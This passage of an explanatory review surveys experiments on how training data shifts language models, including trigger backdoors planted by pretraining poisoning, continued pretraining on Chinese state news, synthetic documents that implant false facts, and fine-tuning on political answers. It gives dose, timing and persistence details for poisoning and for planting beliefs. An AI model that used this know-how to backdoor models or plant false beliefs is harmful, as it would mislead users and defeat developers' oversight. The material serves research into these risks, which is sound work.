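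The fine-tuning examples covered general chat and safety, so they probably contained few arguments against the planted preferences. Part of the drop may instead come from a change in test layout, because Graf and colleagues questioned the base models in the same layout as the planted text and the fine-tuned models in a chat layout. A preference tied to the first layout could remain in the model without showing up in the chat layout.

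The researchers also tried planted texts without labels, which are closer to ordinary web writing. At a share of 0.1%, these moved the largest base model by 18 points, about as much as the labelled version, but fine-tuning left no measurable shift (−0.3 points). In the smallest model, a shift of 9 points remained after fine-tuning, more than with either labelled version. If the trend with size continues, a few million tokens of partisan articles might barely affect the answers of a much larger assistant, but the largest model tested had 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than current models.

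Fading may not be a general rule. Zhang and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters, and these kept a measurable preference through both fine-tuning and preference training. Their results might differ because they used different post-training data or because they wrote the planted dialogues in the chat formats of five existing models.

A much larger amount of planted text also produced a lasting change. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text plus 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. They added another 500 million such tokens in midtraining. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them harmful, such as deceiving the developers. The extra documents cut the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. After supervised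 fine-tuning and preference training, with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rate was still 9%, compared with 34% for a model trained without the documents.

When Tice and colleagues planted the same amount of text about AI systems behaving badly, the rate rose only from 45% to 51%. After post-training, that model made harmful choices less often than the model without planted text. The post-training data included safety examples, which may be why only the shift toward safer behaviour lasted. The researchers also suggest that pretraining on more text about bad behaviour may make the behaviour easier to train out.

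This experiment planted about 10,000 times as many tokens as the smallest amount given to Graf and colleagues' largest model, in some 7.5 million documents instead of 40. Harmful choices also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had generated no documents. The experiment doesn't show how much of the planted text was necessary, or whether a political position would last as well.

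Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a behaviour tied to a trigger and planted in pretraining survived all later training stages in models of up to 4 billion parameters. It persisted more strongly in the larger models, but weakened sharply as the share of planted text fell.

### Why an opinion differs from a trigger

A trigger phrase appears almost nowhere except in the planted documents, so the model doesn't learn a different response to it from other text. But the corpus usually contains many other texts on a political question, and some take the opposite side.

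The loss formula shows why this matters. Suppose that after a certain opening, a texts continue with one claim and b texts continue with its opposite. If the model gives the first claim a probability of p and the second 1 − p, the total loss on those claims is

$$-a\log_2 p - b\log_2(1-p)$$

which is lowest when

$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The model does best by reproducing the proportions in its data. For a trigger phrase, b is zero, so the best value of p is 1. Extra text without the phrase doesn't change that value, so it is the same whether the corpus has 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. The model still needs enough exposures to get close to it, which is presumably why 100 documents failed and 250 worked.

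For an opinion, b usually grows with the corpus. In the earlier congestion charge example, if all the other text on the subject made the opposite claim, the best value of p would fall from 0.20 in the shorter run to 0.024 in the longer one, even though the model had trained on the planted articles the same number of times in both.

Small experiments suggest that models roughly follow the proportions of claims in their training data. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once by a consistent false rule. The models gave the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability they assigned to the two solutions, so training had not favoured the truth. When the errors were random instead, the largest model gave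 the correct solution 59%, measured against all possible errors. Coordinated planted text resembles the consistent rule more than the random errors, since every copy makes the same claim.

Larger models behaved similarly when trained on two conflicting versions of a fact. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), four models with about 1 billion to 4 billion parameters gave each version a probability between 0.34 and 0.43, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for facts without a rival version. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models on text with different shares of false versions. The false versions flipped 5–9% of answers when they made up 10% of the text, and 27–33% when they made up half.

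The formula is a simplification, because a model doesn't learn each question separately. If it has trained on thousands of articles in favour of public transport, it may give a favourable answer about a congestion charge even if few of the articles mention one. Planted text therefore competes with related writing as well as with text that answers the question directly. When the effect is on everything a model writes, planted text competes with the whole corpus. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) accordingly describes the loss of general quality as a function of the share of corrupted tokens. How sensitive the model is to that share depends on its size and the stage of training.

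The product preferences in Graf and colleagues' base models followed the number of planted tokens. This is consistent with the account above if b was close to zero, as it probably was, because few web pages discuss whether Citroen or Renault is better for rural driving. Major political subjects get much more coverage. If 5.4% of Olmo 3's pretraining text is political, as the document counts suggest, that is about 320 billion tokens. The 420,000 tokens that produced gibberish would equal about 1/760,000 of that amount.

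For this reason, the figure of 250 documents can't be applied to political slant. On taxation or abortion, the amount of planted text needed probably grows with the amount already written on the subject. A little-known candidate or a new local by-law is more like the trigger phrase because little else has been written about it, so a few thousand short texts might shift a base model whatever the size of the corpus. None of these experiments planted political positions, so both predictions are untested.

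## Continued pretraining on partisan or state-written text

Because training a model from scratch is so expensive, researchers who want to test the effects of real political text usually continue pretraining an existing model. The most detailed experiment of this kind used Chinese news. It is one of six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether government control of the press affects how models describe that government. The other five studies look for state-written text in training data and for signs of its influence in commercial models.

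### Training Llama 2 on Chinese state news

The experiment started from the base version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, an older Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. The researchers trained separate copies of it on three sets of documents:

- scripted news, meaning articles that Chinese newspapers printed on the central government's orders and from its text
- other news from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length
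- Chinese web pages from CulturaX, a public training corpus, matched by length only and chosen to share little wording with state-coordinated text

They saved a copy of each model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They then used supervised fine-tuning on the same 6,706 mostly English examples to make each saved copy, and the original Llama 2, able to answer questions. They tested the models on 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o compared the trained model's answer with the original model's and picked the answer more favourable to China.

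After training on only 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 6 or 7 points. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the questions insert different names into about 19 templates, such as whether a leader is a dictator. The score also measures how often answers moved, not how far, so many small changes could produce the same 80% as a few large changes plus a general drift.

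Some of the changes were large. The table summarises each model's answer to the question "Is China an autocracy?"

| Additional training (64,000 examples) | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democratic country with a socialist form of democracy |
| Other state-controlled news | No, its system is a hybrid |
| General web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |

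The two comparison sets help to separate possible causes. Any additional Chinese text might make Llama 2 more favourable to China, either because Chinese writers are more favourable on average or because the model's Chinese improves and the judge prefers fluent answers. The web pages measure that effect. The unscripted articles measure what the subjects and official tone of a controlled press might add. The remaining difference is the effect of the government's own scripts.

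All three sets made the answers more favourable, and the scripted articles had the strongest effect. Part of the 80% therefore comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. For example, the original model's answer to a question about local elections called them fair "to a certain extent". After training on web pages, the answer called them fair and just, and wrongly described a multi-party system.

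The match between scripted and unscripted news is loose. The topic categories were as broad as "business and finance", so the scripted articles may still have covered leaders and party meetings more often. The researchers also dropped about 13% of the scripted articles, for which they found no counterpart. But the unscripted articles came from state-controlled newspapers too, so the gap between the two sets understates the total effect of state control.

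Waight and colleagues found the same ordering of the three sets when each answer was rated on its own instead of against another, and when they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Both experiments, like most of this kind, used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Using a quarter as many added parameters made little difference.

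Translating the fine-tuning examples into Chinese did make the shift smaller for all three sets of documents. Commercial assistants are post-trained on far more than 6,706 examples, some of them presumably in Chinese, so a similar amount of scripted news would probably move their answers less.

### Spillover to other languages

The researchers also asked the scripted-news model the questions about China in other languages. The shift was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, smaller in Korean, and smaller still in languages such as Russian and Spanish. English answers also shifted, but less than Chinese ones. Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China.

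Waight and colleagues attribute this pattern to shared tokens. Traditional Chinese and Japanese use many of the same characters as the simplified Chinese of the training articles, so the model processes them partly with the same tokens. Vietnamese, which has many words of Chinese origin but uses the Latin alphabet, was among the less affected languages. That result fits this explanation, but the experiment did not vary token overlap independently of other similarities between languages.

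In practice, this means that testing a model in English can miss a slant that it picked up from text in another language.

### How little text this was

The paper calls the 6,400 examples documents, but each was a passage of at most 512 tokens, so together they contain at most about 3.3 million tokens. Each set contained 41,517 articles and the full run used 64,000 examples, so the training must have split long articles, repeated some, or both.

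Tice and colleagues used 550 billion tokens in their experiment with documents about AI systems, and they put that amount at about a quarter of Llama 2's training text. Llama 2 therefore trained on roughly 2 trillion tokens, and 3.3 million tokens is about 0.00016% of that, or one in 600,000. Even the full run of 64,000 examples is about 0.0016%.

These shares make the model look easier to shift than it is, because the scripted articles had several advantages over ordinary pretraining text. During the 100 weight adjustments needed to process 6,400 examples, the model trained only on these articles, so the loss included almost no opposing claims. If the same text had been spread evenly through 2 trillion tokens, other material, some of it critical of the Chinese government, would have dominated almost every adjustment.

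The articles also came last in training. Training repeatedly changes the same parameters, so new examples can partly overwrite what a model learned from old ones, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The researchers kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, constant. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining, which limits how much the last texts can change the model.

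Language probably mattered as well. Suppose that one in a thousand of Llama 2's training tokens was Chinese, and that 5% of the Chinese text was political, about the proportion found in English corpora. The model would then have seen about 100 million tokens of Chinese political text, and the scripted articles would equal about 3% of that. This is about 20,000 times larger than 0.00016%, their size relative to all the training data. A model trained on a lot of Chinese would have more Chinese political text to offset the same articles.

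All three sets of documents had these advantages, so the experiment can't show how much each advantage contributed. Other experiments give some evidence on timing and on text in a familiar language.

### Early or late in pretraining

The best evidence on timing comes from Tice and colleagues, who also varied when their models trained on the documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. Some models trained on these documents throughout, for a total of 5.5 billion tokens, and others trained on them only late. One of the late versions trained on 500 million tokens of them during midtraining, at the same 1% share. Another had none until after midtraining, when it trained on an additional billion tokens, half from the documents and half repeated from midtraining.

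In the base models, documents about good behaviour lowered the rate of harmful choices more when they were inserted late, and documents about bad behaviour raised it more. The midtraining result is surprising because the model trained on the documents throughout had seen the same midtraining documents, plus ten times as many earlier. If only recency mattered, the two models should have behaved about the same. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

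After post-training, the order was less clear. Without an instruction to behave well, the model that saw the good-behaviour documents throughout made harmful choices 13.2% of the time. The model that saw them only at the very end, and saw a tenth as much of this text, did so 15.2% of the time.

Late text may not be ten times as effective. No version of the model was trained with 500 million tokens spread over the whole of training, so 5.5 billion may have been far more than it needed. Planted text also made up 50% of the data when it was added at the very end, compared with 1% when it was spread throughout, so the late version's result combines the effects of timing and concentration.

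Documents about bad behaviour had no harmful effect that lasted through post-training when the model saw them throughout training, but some late insertions did leave the finished assistant making more harmful choices. The text that a developer adds in midtraining may therefore be a better target for someone trying to shift a model than the much larger web crawl used before it.

Filtering text out changed more of the training data than adding text did, and it had a smaller effect. Tice and colleagues used a list of terms to filter out material about AI, which affected 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and replaced it with other web text. This lowered the base model's rate of harmful choices from 45% to 31%, while adding good-behaviour documents equal to 1% of the tokens lowered it to 9%. The filter was blunt and probably removed many harmless pages, but the comparison suggests that a developer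 can counter an unwanted tendency by adding much less text than they would have to remove to delete its apparent source.

### Partisan news and Reddit posts in English

An earlier experiment tested partisan text in a language the models already knew well. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two small early models, GPT-2 and the base version of RoBERTa, which has about 125 million parameters. They used six sets of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles, and three similar sets of Reddit posts, with non-political forums as the centre. They removed hateful posts so that any shift would come from acceptable political writing.

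The left-leaning Reddit set had about 797,000 posts averaging 44.5 tokens each, or 35 million tokens in total. That is about as much text as the full run of the Chinese experiment used, and the models trained on it for up to 20 passes.

Feng and colleagues measured the result with the Political Compass Test, whose axes run from −10 to 10. RoBERTa predicts missing words, so they gave it each proposition followed by "I … with this statement" and compared the probabilities it assigned to words such as "agree" and "oppose" in the gap. Continued pretraining on the left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian).

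That was the exception. Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right, but most of the shifts were small. For RoBERTa, the average changes were:

| Type of text | Social axis | Economic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News articles | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The researchers suggest that Reddit had more influence on social questions because its users argue more about them, while newspapers cover the economy. However, the test is so sensitive to wording that changes of less than one point are weak evidence, even when the wording is the same before and after training.

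They also tried to produce an extreme model by training RoBERTa on a larger amount of partisan text and for more passes. Its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score changed somewhat but never approached either end of the scale. This fits the loss formula, because training on more posts from a left-leaning forum moves a model toward the typical post there but not past it, so a more extreme model would require more extreme text.

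Models trained on text from after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 mostly ended up further from the centre than models trained on earlier text from the same kinds of sources. The researchers attribute this to growing polarisation, but the amount of text may also have contributed, since the left-leaning Reddit set had more than twice as many posts from after the inauguration as before.

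The continued pretraining also slightly affected other tasks. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned four of the partisan RoBERTa models to detect hate speech. On hate speech against Black people, the model trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9% and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0%. On hate speech against white people, the news model scored 86.2% and the Reddit model 86.9%.

These English results are less dramatic than the Chinese one, as we would expect if models are harder to shift in familiar languages. But RoBERTa is about a hundred times smaller than the model in the Chinese study, and the two teams measured different things. A model that moved by half a point on the Political Compass might well win 80% of head-to-head comparisons with its earlier version.

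### State-written text in real training data

The Chinese experiment would matter little if developers' training data contained no state-written text, so Waight and colleagues searched for it in the Chinese part of CulturaX, which has about 189 million documents. They looked for overlap with what they call state-coordinated media, meaning scripted news and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes content approved by the Communist Party. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the threshold. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one text had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant put the figure at 95%.

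About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Most of the matches shared only some passages with the state articles. Only 12% came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the copied text.

The researchers point out that 3.1 million is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. But the Wikipedia figure leaves out copies of its text on other sites, while the 3.1 million includes copied wording from anywhere on the web. When they searched for overlap with Wikipedia articles in the same way, state-coordinated text still appeared in 12 times as many documents.

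A model trained on all of CulturaX would see 3.1 million matching documents, about 480 times the 6,400 examples in the experiment. But they would be scattered among 60 times as many other Chinese documents, and most would come well before the end of training. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how far they would move a model. They probably have the most influence on questions about leaders and party institutions, where they make up the largest share of the text.

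### Signs of influence in commercial models

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models had memorised state-coordinated phrases. They gave the models the first ten words of 1,000 typical 20-word phrases and checked whether they completed the rest almost exactly. The models did so for between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. In CulturaX, the openings of the state phrases had a wider variety of endings, so these phrases were not simply easier to guess.

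If a model's answers draw mainly on text in the language of the question, state-written text should make its Chinese answers more favourable to the Chinese government than its English ones. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that the nine human judges could not tell which was which. On questions about China, the judges rated the answer to the Chinese-language version as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

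With a language model as judge, the figures for questions about China were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. For both companies, the larger model showed the larger gap. The pattern also held for 952 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These results could also arise because Chinese-language writing is more favourable to China even without state control, or because developers train their assistants differently in each language. The last of the six studies therefore looked at 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' answers about it were in its main language compared with English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed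 little between languages or were slightly more critical in the local one.

The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so it is not a general tendency to be more positive in those languages. The pattern is still a correlation. Several of the least free countries, such as Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, have languages with little text online, and government sites might supply much of that text even without censorship.

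Newer models show the same relationship. *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, covers GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and several others. Unlike the original study, it excludes questions that a model refused to answer. This matters most for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused a third of the questions. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers in Good Authority, reports no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models in this way.

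Waight and colleagues argue that state influence through training data best explains the results of their six studies taken together, though they consider no single study decisive. Their measure of state-coordinated text covers only part of what governments write or control, and they do not know how closely their training experiment resembles commercial training. A direct test would require training large models from scratch on different mixes of data, which they consider too expensive.

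## Teaching a model a new or false fact

A factual claim is easier to study than a political position. Researchers can invent a claim that appears nowhere in the original training data, control how often a model trains on it, and check whether the model repeats it. These experiments show how a single exposure affects a model, and why a few thousand documents are enough to teach it some false claims but not others.

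### How models learn and forget a fact

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and added 120 invented passages, such as a history of the fortieth government of Mars, to the training data. Forty passages appeared once, another forty appeared ten times verbatim, and the last forty appeared ten times in different wordings. Repeats came 100 training steps apart, at about 4 million tokens per step. Ordinary pretraining then continued for 1,500 steps.

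Throughout, the researchers gave the models unfinished sentences about the passages and recorded the probability they assigned to the right ending. Some sentences came word for word from a passage, some were paraphrases, and some combined several statements.

Each exposure to a fact raised the probability the model assigned to it within a few steps, and the probability then fell until the next exposure. Part of each gain remained, so the gains added up. Identical copies raised the probability more than reworded ones, but that gain also faded faster, and by the end the two versions had nearly the same effect. The larger model gained more from each exposure. Models that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than models that had trained on 170 billion.

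Forgetting followed a simple pattern. If R is the fraction of the peak gain that remains t steps after the peak, then

$$R(t_2) = R(t_1) - a\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

After 500 billion tokens of pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 25% of its peak gain on sentences taken word for word from the passages each time the number of steps grew tenfold (a = 0.25) when it was trained on identical copies, and 21% (a = 0.21) when it was trained on reworded ones. It therefore forgot as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

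If this trend continued, the 7-billion-parameter model would lose the whole gain between 70 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens after the last exposure, depending on the type of sentence and the stage of pretraining. This is a long extrapolation, because the researchers tracked forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens. They infer that a model can't learn a fact that recurs less often than this, however long it trains. If the limit were 100 billion tokens, a fact would need about 60 evenly spaced exposures in a run of 5.9 trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's, just to keep the gains from fading completely. The study measured probabilities, so it doesn't show how many exposures a model needs before it states the fact in an answer.

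Batch size, the number of texts processed in each training step, also matters. When batches were a sixteenth the size, each exposure had a larger effect, but the model was projected to lose the whole gain sooner, after 2 billion to 9 billion tokens. Continued pretraining and fine-tuning usually use small batches, so they may teach a fact quickly but make it easier to lose in later training.

### How much a model can store

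A model can also store only a limited number of facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They measured the facts in bits, so a birth city drawn at random from 200 carries about 7.6 bits. When the models saw each fact 1,000 times, mostly in different wordings, they stored about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain. A later estimate of capacity, cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), is about 3.6 bits per parameter.

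These figures describe how many exposures it takes to fill a model with facts. A fact taught on its own may need far fewer, because few other facts compete with it for the model's capacity.

Junk text in the training data makes facts harder to store. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on seven tokens of junk text for every token of biography, the models stored a twentieth as much after 100 exposures as they had without the junk. With 300 exposures, they still stored only a third of the junk-free amount. Starting every biography with the same marker, as a web page might start with its domain name, reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one, apparently because the models learned to store more from text with the marker.

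### Thresholds below which a model learns almost nothing

A model can learn almost none of the facts in a set of documents if those documents make up too small a share of its training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies with educational web pages and tested whether models could complete statements such as where a person was born. For a model with 70 million parameters trained on 320,000 biographies, accuracy stayed near zero when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training tokens, and began to improve steadily only above about 30%. A model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies stayed near zero up to 30%, then reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters showed similar jumps.

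Longer training hardly helped. At a share of 20%, the smallest model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times over 512 billion tokens and still learned almost none of them. It had enough capacity to store them. If the biographies were as varied as Allen-Zhu and Li's, they held less than 20 million bits of information, and a model of that size should be able to store about 140 million.

Gu and colleagues attribute the result to how a model divides its limited capacity. Training reduces the average loss over all the text, so a model does best to use its capacity where that lowers the loss most. A rare fact has little effect on the average, so general patterns in web text are a better use of the space. Larger models have already captured the most useful patterns, so rarer facts become worth storing. In the experiments, the minimum frequency at which a model learned a fact was inversely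 proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare.

The researchers confirmed this by removing data. When the biographies' share of the training data was low enough to preserve the 410-million-parameter model's general abilities, the model learned almost nothing from the full set. When they kept only a random 56% of the people and showed each one's biography more often, accuracy on the whole set rose to about 40%, but it was near zero when they kept 62.5%.

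The 30% threshold covered 320,000 biographies, so each made up only about 0.0001% of the training tokens and came up about once every 110 million tokens. If the measured trend continued up to 7 billion parameters, a model of that size would need to see a fact about once every 23 billion tokens, or about 250 times in a run of 5.9 trillion tokens. This requirement is stricter than the limit Chang and colleagues estimated, but not by much given how differently the two teams arrived at their figures.

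These thresholds help to explain when a fixed number of planted documents is enough. In the longest run by Souly and colleagues, which used 260 billion tokens, the 250 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish appeared about once every billion tokens, far more often than either threshold requires. In a run of 5.9 trillion tokens, the same documents would be about 24 billion tokens apart, which is near the stricter threshold for a 7-billion-parameter model. If a trigger response fades as a fact does, longer runs would need proportionally more documents, but no one has tested this at that scale.

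### New facts in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer factual questions from memory, and varied how many of the training examples contained facts the model did not already know. The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As they learned the unknown facts, they also gave more wrong answers to other questions, and the increase was proportional to the number of unknown examples learned.

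*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two possible explanations for such hallucinations from earlier work. The model may learn to answer any unfamiliar question confidently, as it did the unfamiliar training examples. Alternatively, training on a new fact may make the words of the answer more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Google DeepMind's *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) studied this second effect, which it calls priming, with 1,320 varied texts. After learning one of the texts, a model often used that text's content where it didn't belong. The researchers developed two remedies that reduced priming by 50–95% while the models still learned the new text. One adds intermediate text to ease the model towards the new fact, and the other discards part of each parameter update.

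Leakage of this kind could be mistaken for a change of view. If a model trains on articles about one politician's scandal and then mentions that scandal in answers about other politicians, a judge might record a general shift against politicians. Asking the model an unrelated question would help to distinguish leakage from a change of view. In *what happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a false claim changed its assessment of related claims in the expected direction, but it also changed its assessment of control claims that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model left its assessment of the control claims mostly unchanged, but it did not always revise the related claims.

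### Planting false facts with synthetic documents

Anthropic researchers developed a more effective method called synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes several paragraphs about a world where the false claim is true, then writes thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers. The target model trains on these documents by predicting the next token, so the method resembles continued pretraining more than supervised fine-tuning, despite its name. Anthropic also trains Claude this way, using documents that reflect the principles it wants Claude to follow.

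*Believe It or Not* tested the method on 24 false claims, usually with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. For each claim, the model trained on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (20 million tokens in total), mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim, or $16 with a cheaper model.

A claim typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. With 10,000 documents, the more plausible claims already strongly affected the model's answers to direct questions. The effect of the least plausible ones kept growing up to 40,000 documents.

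For the more plausible claims, training on 2,000 documents 20 times worked about as well as training on 40,000 once. For an implausible claim about a convention in computer code, the rate of false answers was 80% with the 40,000 documents and 50% with the repeated 2,000. A model trained only on paraphrases of one description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on many kinds of documents, but it was much less likely to use the claim when reasoning about related subjects.

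The apparent reliability of the documents made little difference. Replacing the invented people and institutions with well-known real ones, or removing them altogether, produced no clear change. The researchers also put a notice at the top of every document saying that its purpose was to make language models believe something false, but this reduced the effect only for the most implausible claims. When asked, the model could easily tell that documents with the notice were false, but it still absorbed their content during training. Training on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the claim was true did prevent the effect. The model apparently learned to play a role, and it gave its usual answers once the instruction was gone.

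This suggests that labelling a claim as false in the training data may not be enough to keep a model from learning it. The study did not test articles that debunk a claim, which differ from these documents because they argue against the claim throughout.

### How firmly a planted claim holds

A model may repeat a false sentence without using it in any other way, so the researchers tested the claims in three further respects.

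The first test was whether the model applied a planted claim without being asked about it. After training on documents saying that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), the model was asked to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. Most planted claims affected answers to tasks like these, including some tasks several steps removed from the claim.

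They then challenged the claims in three ways. They told the model that it had just trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim over four turns. Most claims persisted through all three tests. Giving a reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, up to 1,200 tokens to think before answering made almost no difference.

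Several of the 24 claims concerned political events, including a vote on abortion. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed protections for abortion rights. The planted documents said it had passed by 52% to 48%. Even after the warning about false training, the model answered that the amendment had passed and added that this had triggered a six-week abortion ban. A version that had received the false account only in its instructions gave the correct result after the same warning.

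Finally, the researchers examined the model's internal activity with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers a model computes while reading them. An ordinary probe classified most of the planted claims as true. The researchers then planted 20 false and 20 true claims in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and trained a stricter probe to separate planted falsehoods from truths. It identified most of the falsehoods, so the model still represented many planted claims differently from real knowledge. This doesn't prove that the model treats them as false, because the probe may partly respond to quirks of the generated documents, such as how often they describe something as surprising.

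In *Believe It or Not*, editing a model's parameters directly, without training documents, gave shallower results. Edited models often adopted one detail of a claim and kept the rest of their original account. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* shows that direct editing can still do damage. The researchers inserted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's parameters, and the model performed as well as before on other medical tasks. They tested the method on 1,025 such facts.

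### Claims that conflict with what a model knows

The claims differed most in how much of the model's existing knowledge they contradicted.

| Type of claim | Example of a planted falsehood | What contradicts it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing the model has read | Held up well; the stricter probe missed all five |
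| Earlier event | Kansas passed the abortion amendment | Reports of the event | Held up well; the stricter probe missed three of five |
| Technical detail | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Specialist knowledge | Mostly held under challenge, but the stricter probe caught it |
| Basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Much of physics | Often appeared in direct answers but gave way under scrutiny |

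The results for the first type need some caution. The researchers chose surprising real events and planted the claim that these events had not happened, so the unchanged model already favoured many of the false versions.

The claims about basic knowledge passed some tests and failed others. The model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, and the training also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when researchers asked the model to criticise a text stating the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Most of the nine claims in this group also did poorly when the model had to compare a full true account with a full false one. They included claims that the Berlin Wall was a Western fabrication and that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places.

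The researchers could partly predict which claims the model would learn. Before training, they gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Asking the model to rate a claim's plausibility was less predictive.

The false answer's initial probability is probably part of the explanation. Raising it from one in ten to an even chance means increasing its odds ninefold, while starting from one in 10,000 means increasing them about ten-thousandfold. Related knowledge also matters. Little else that a model knows depends on how Kansas voted in August 2022, so once the planted documents have displaced the reports of that vote, few facts remain to contradict them. The law of gravity is connected to orbits, tides and thousands of worked problems. The planted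 documents can't replace all of this material, and a question that draws on any of it can bring back the original answer.

The claim that the climate is not warming contradicts far more of a model's training data than a false result for a local vote does. It would probably take more documents to teach, and the model would probably be more likely to stop asserting it when questioned.

Planted facts also carried over to other languages. The documents used to train Llama 3.3 on the false facts were all in English, but the model gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. In the experiment with Chinese state news, the shift was much weaker in most other languages. Specific facts may transfer more readily than general attitudes, though the studies used different models and measured different things. Another study, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*,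 trained models on liberal and conservative conversations and found that the ideological shift was weaker on questions further from the subjects of the training data.

Across models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones accepted the planted claims at least as readily as the smaller ones. The altered model gave far fewer false answers when a search tool returned a detailed and accurate account. However, a detailed false account swayed an unaltered model about as easily, so the benefit of search depends mainly on the quality of the pages it finds.

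All 24 claims were about facts, and the researchers say that implanting values may work differently. A document can replace the result of the Kansas vote with another result, but the question of whether abortion should be legal has no single answer to replace, and the model has already read many arguments on both sides.

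## Supervised fine-tuning on political answers

Supervised fine-tuning is an effective way to change a model's political slant, though a poor way to add facts. Researchers have shifted models' answers on several political subjects at once by training them on 1,000 short answers, and sometimes on fewer than 100. The model has already learned the arguments on both sides in pretraining, so the examples only have to change which side its answers favor.

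### Why small sets have large effects

A thousand answers of up to 100 words each come to roughly 130,000 tokens at most, a tiny fraction of Llama 2's pretraining text. But as in the experiment with Chinese state news, the new data contains almost nothing on the other side. If all the answers are conservative, they all push the model in the same direction.

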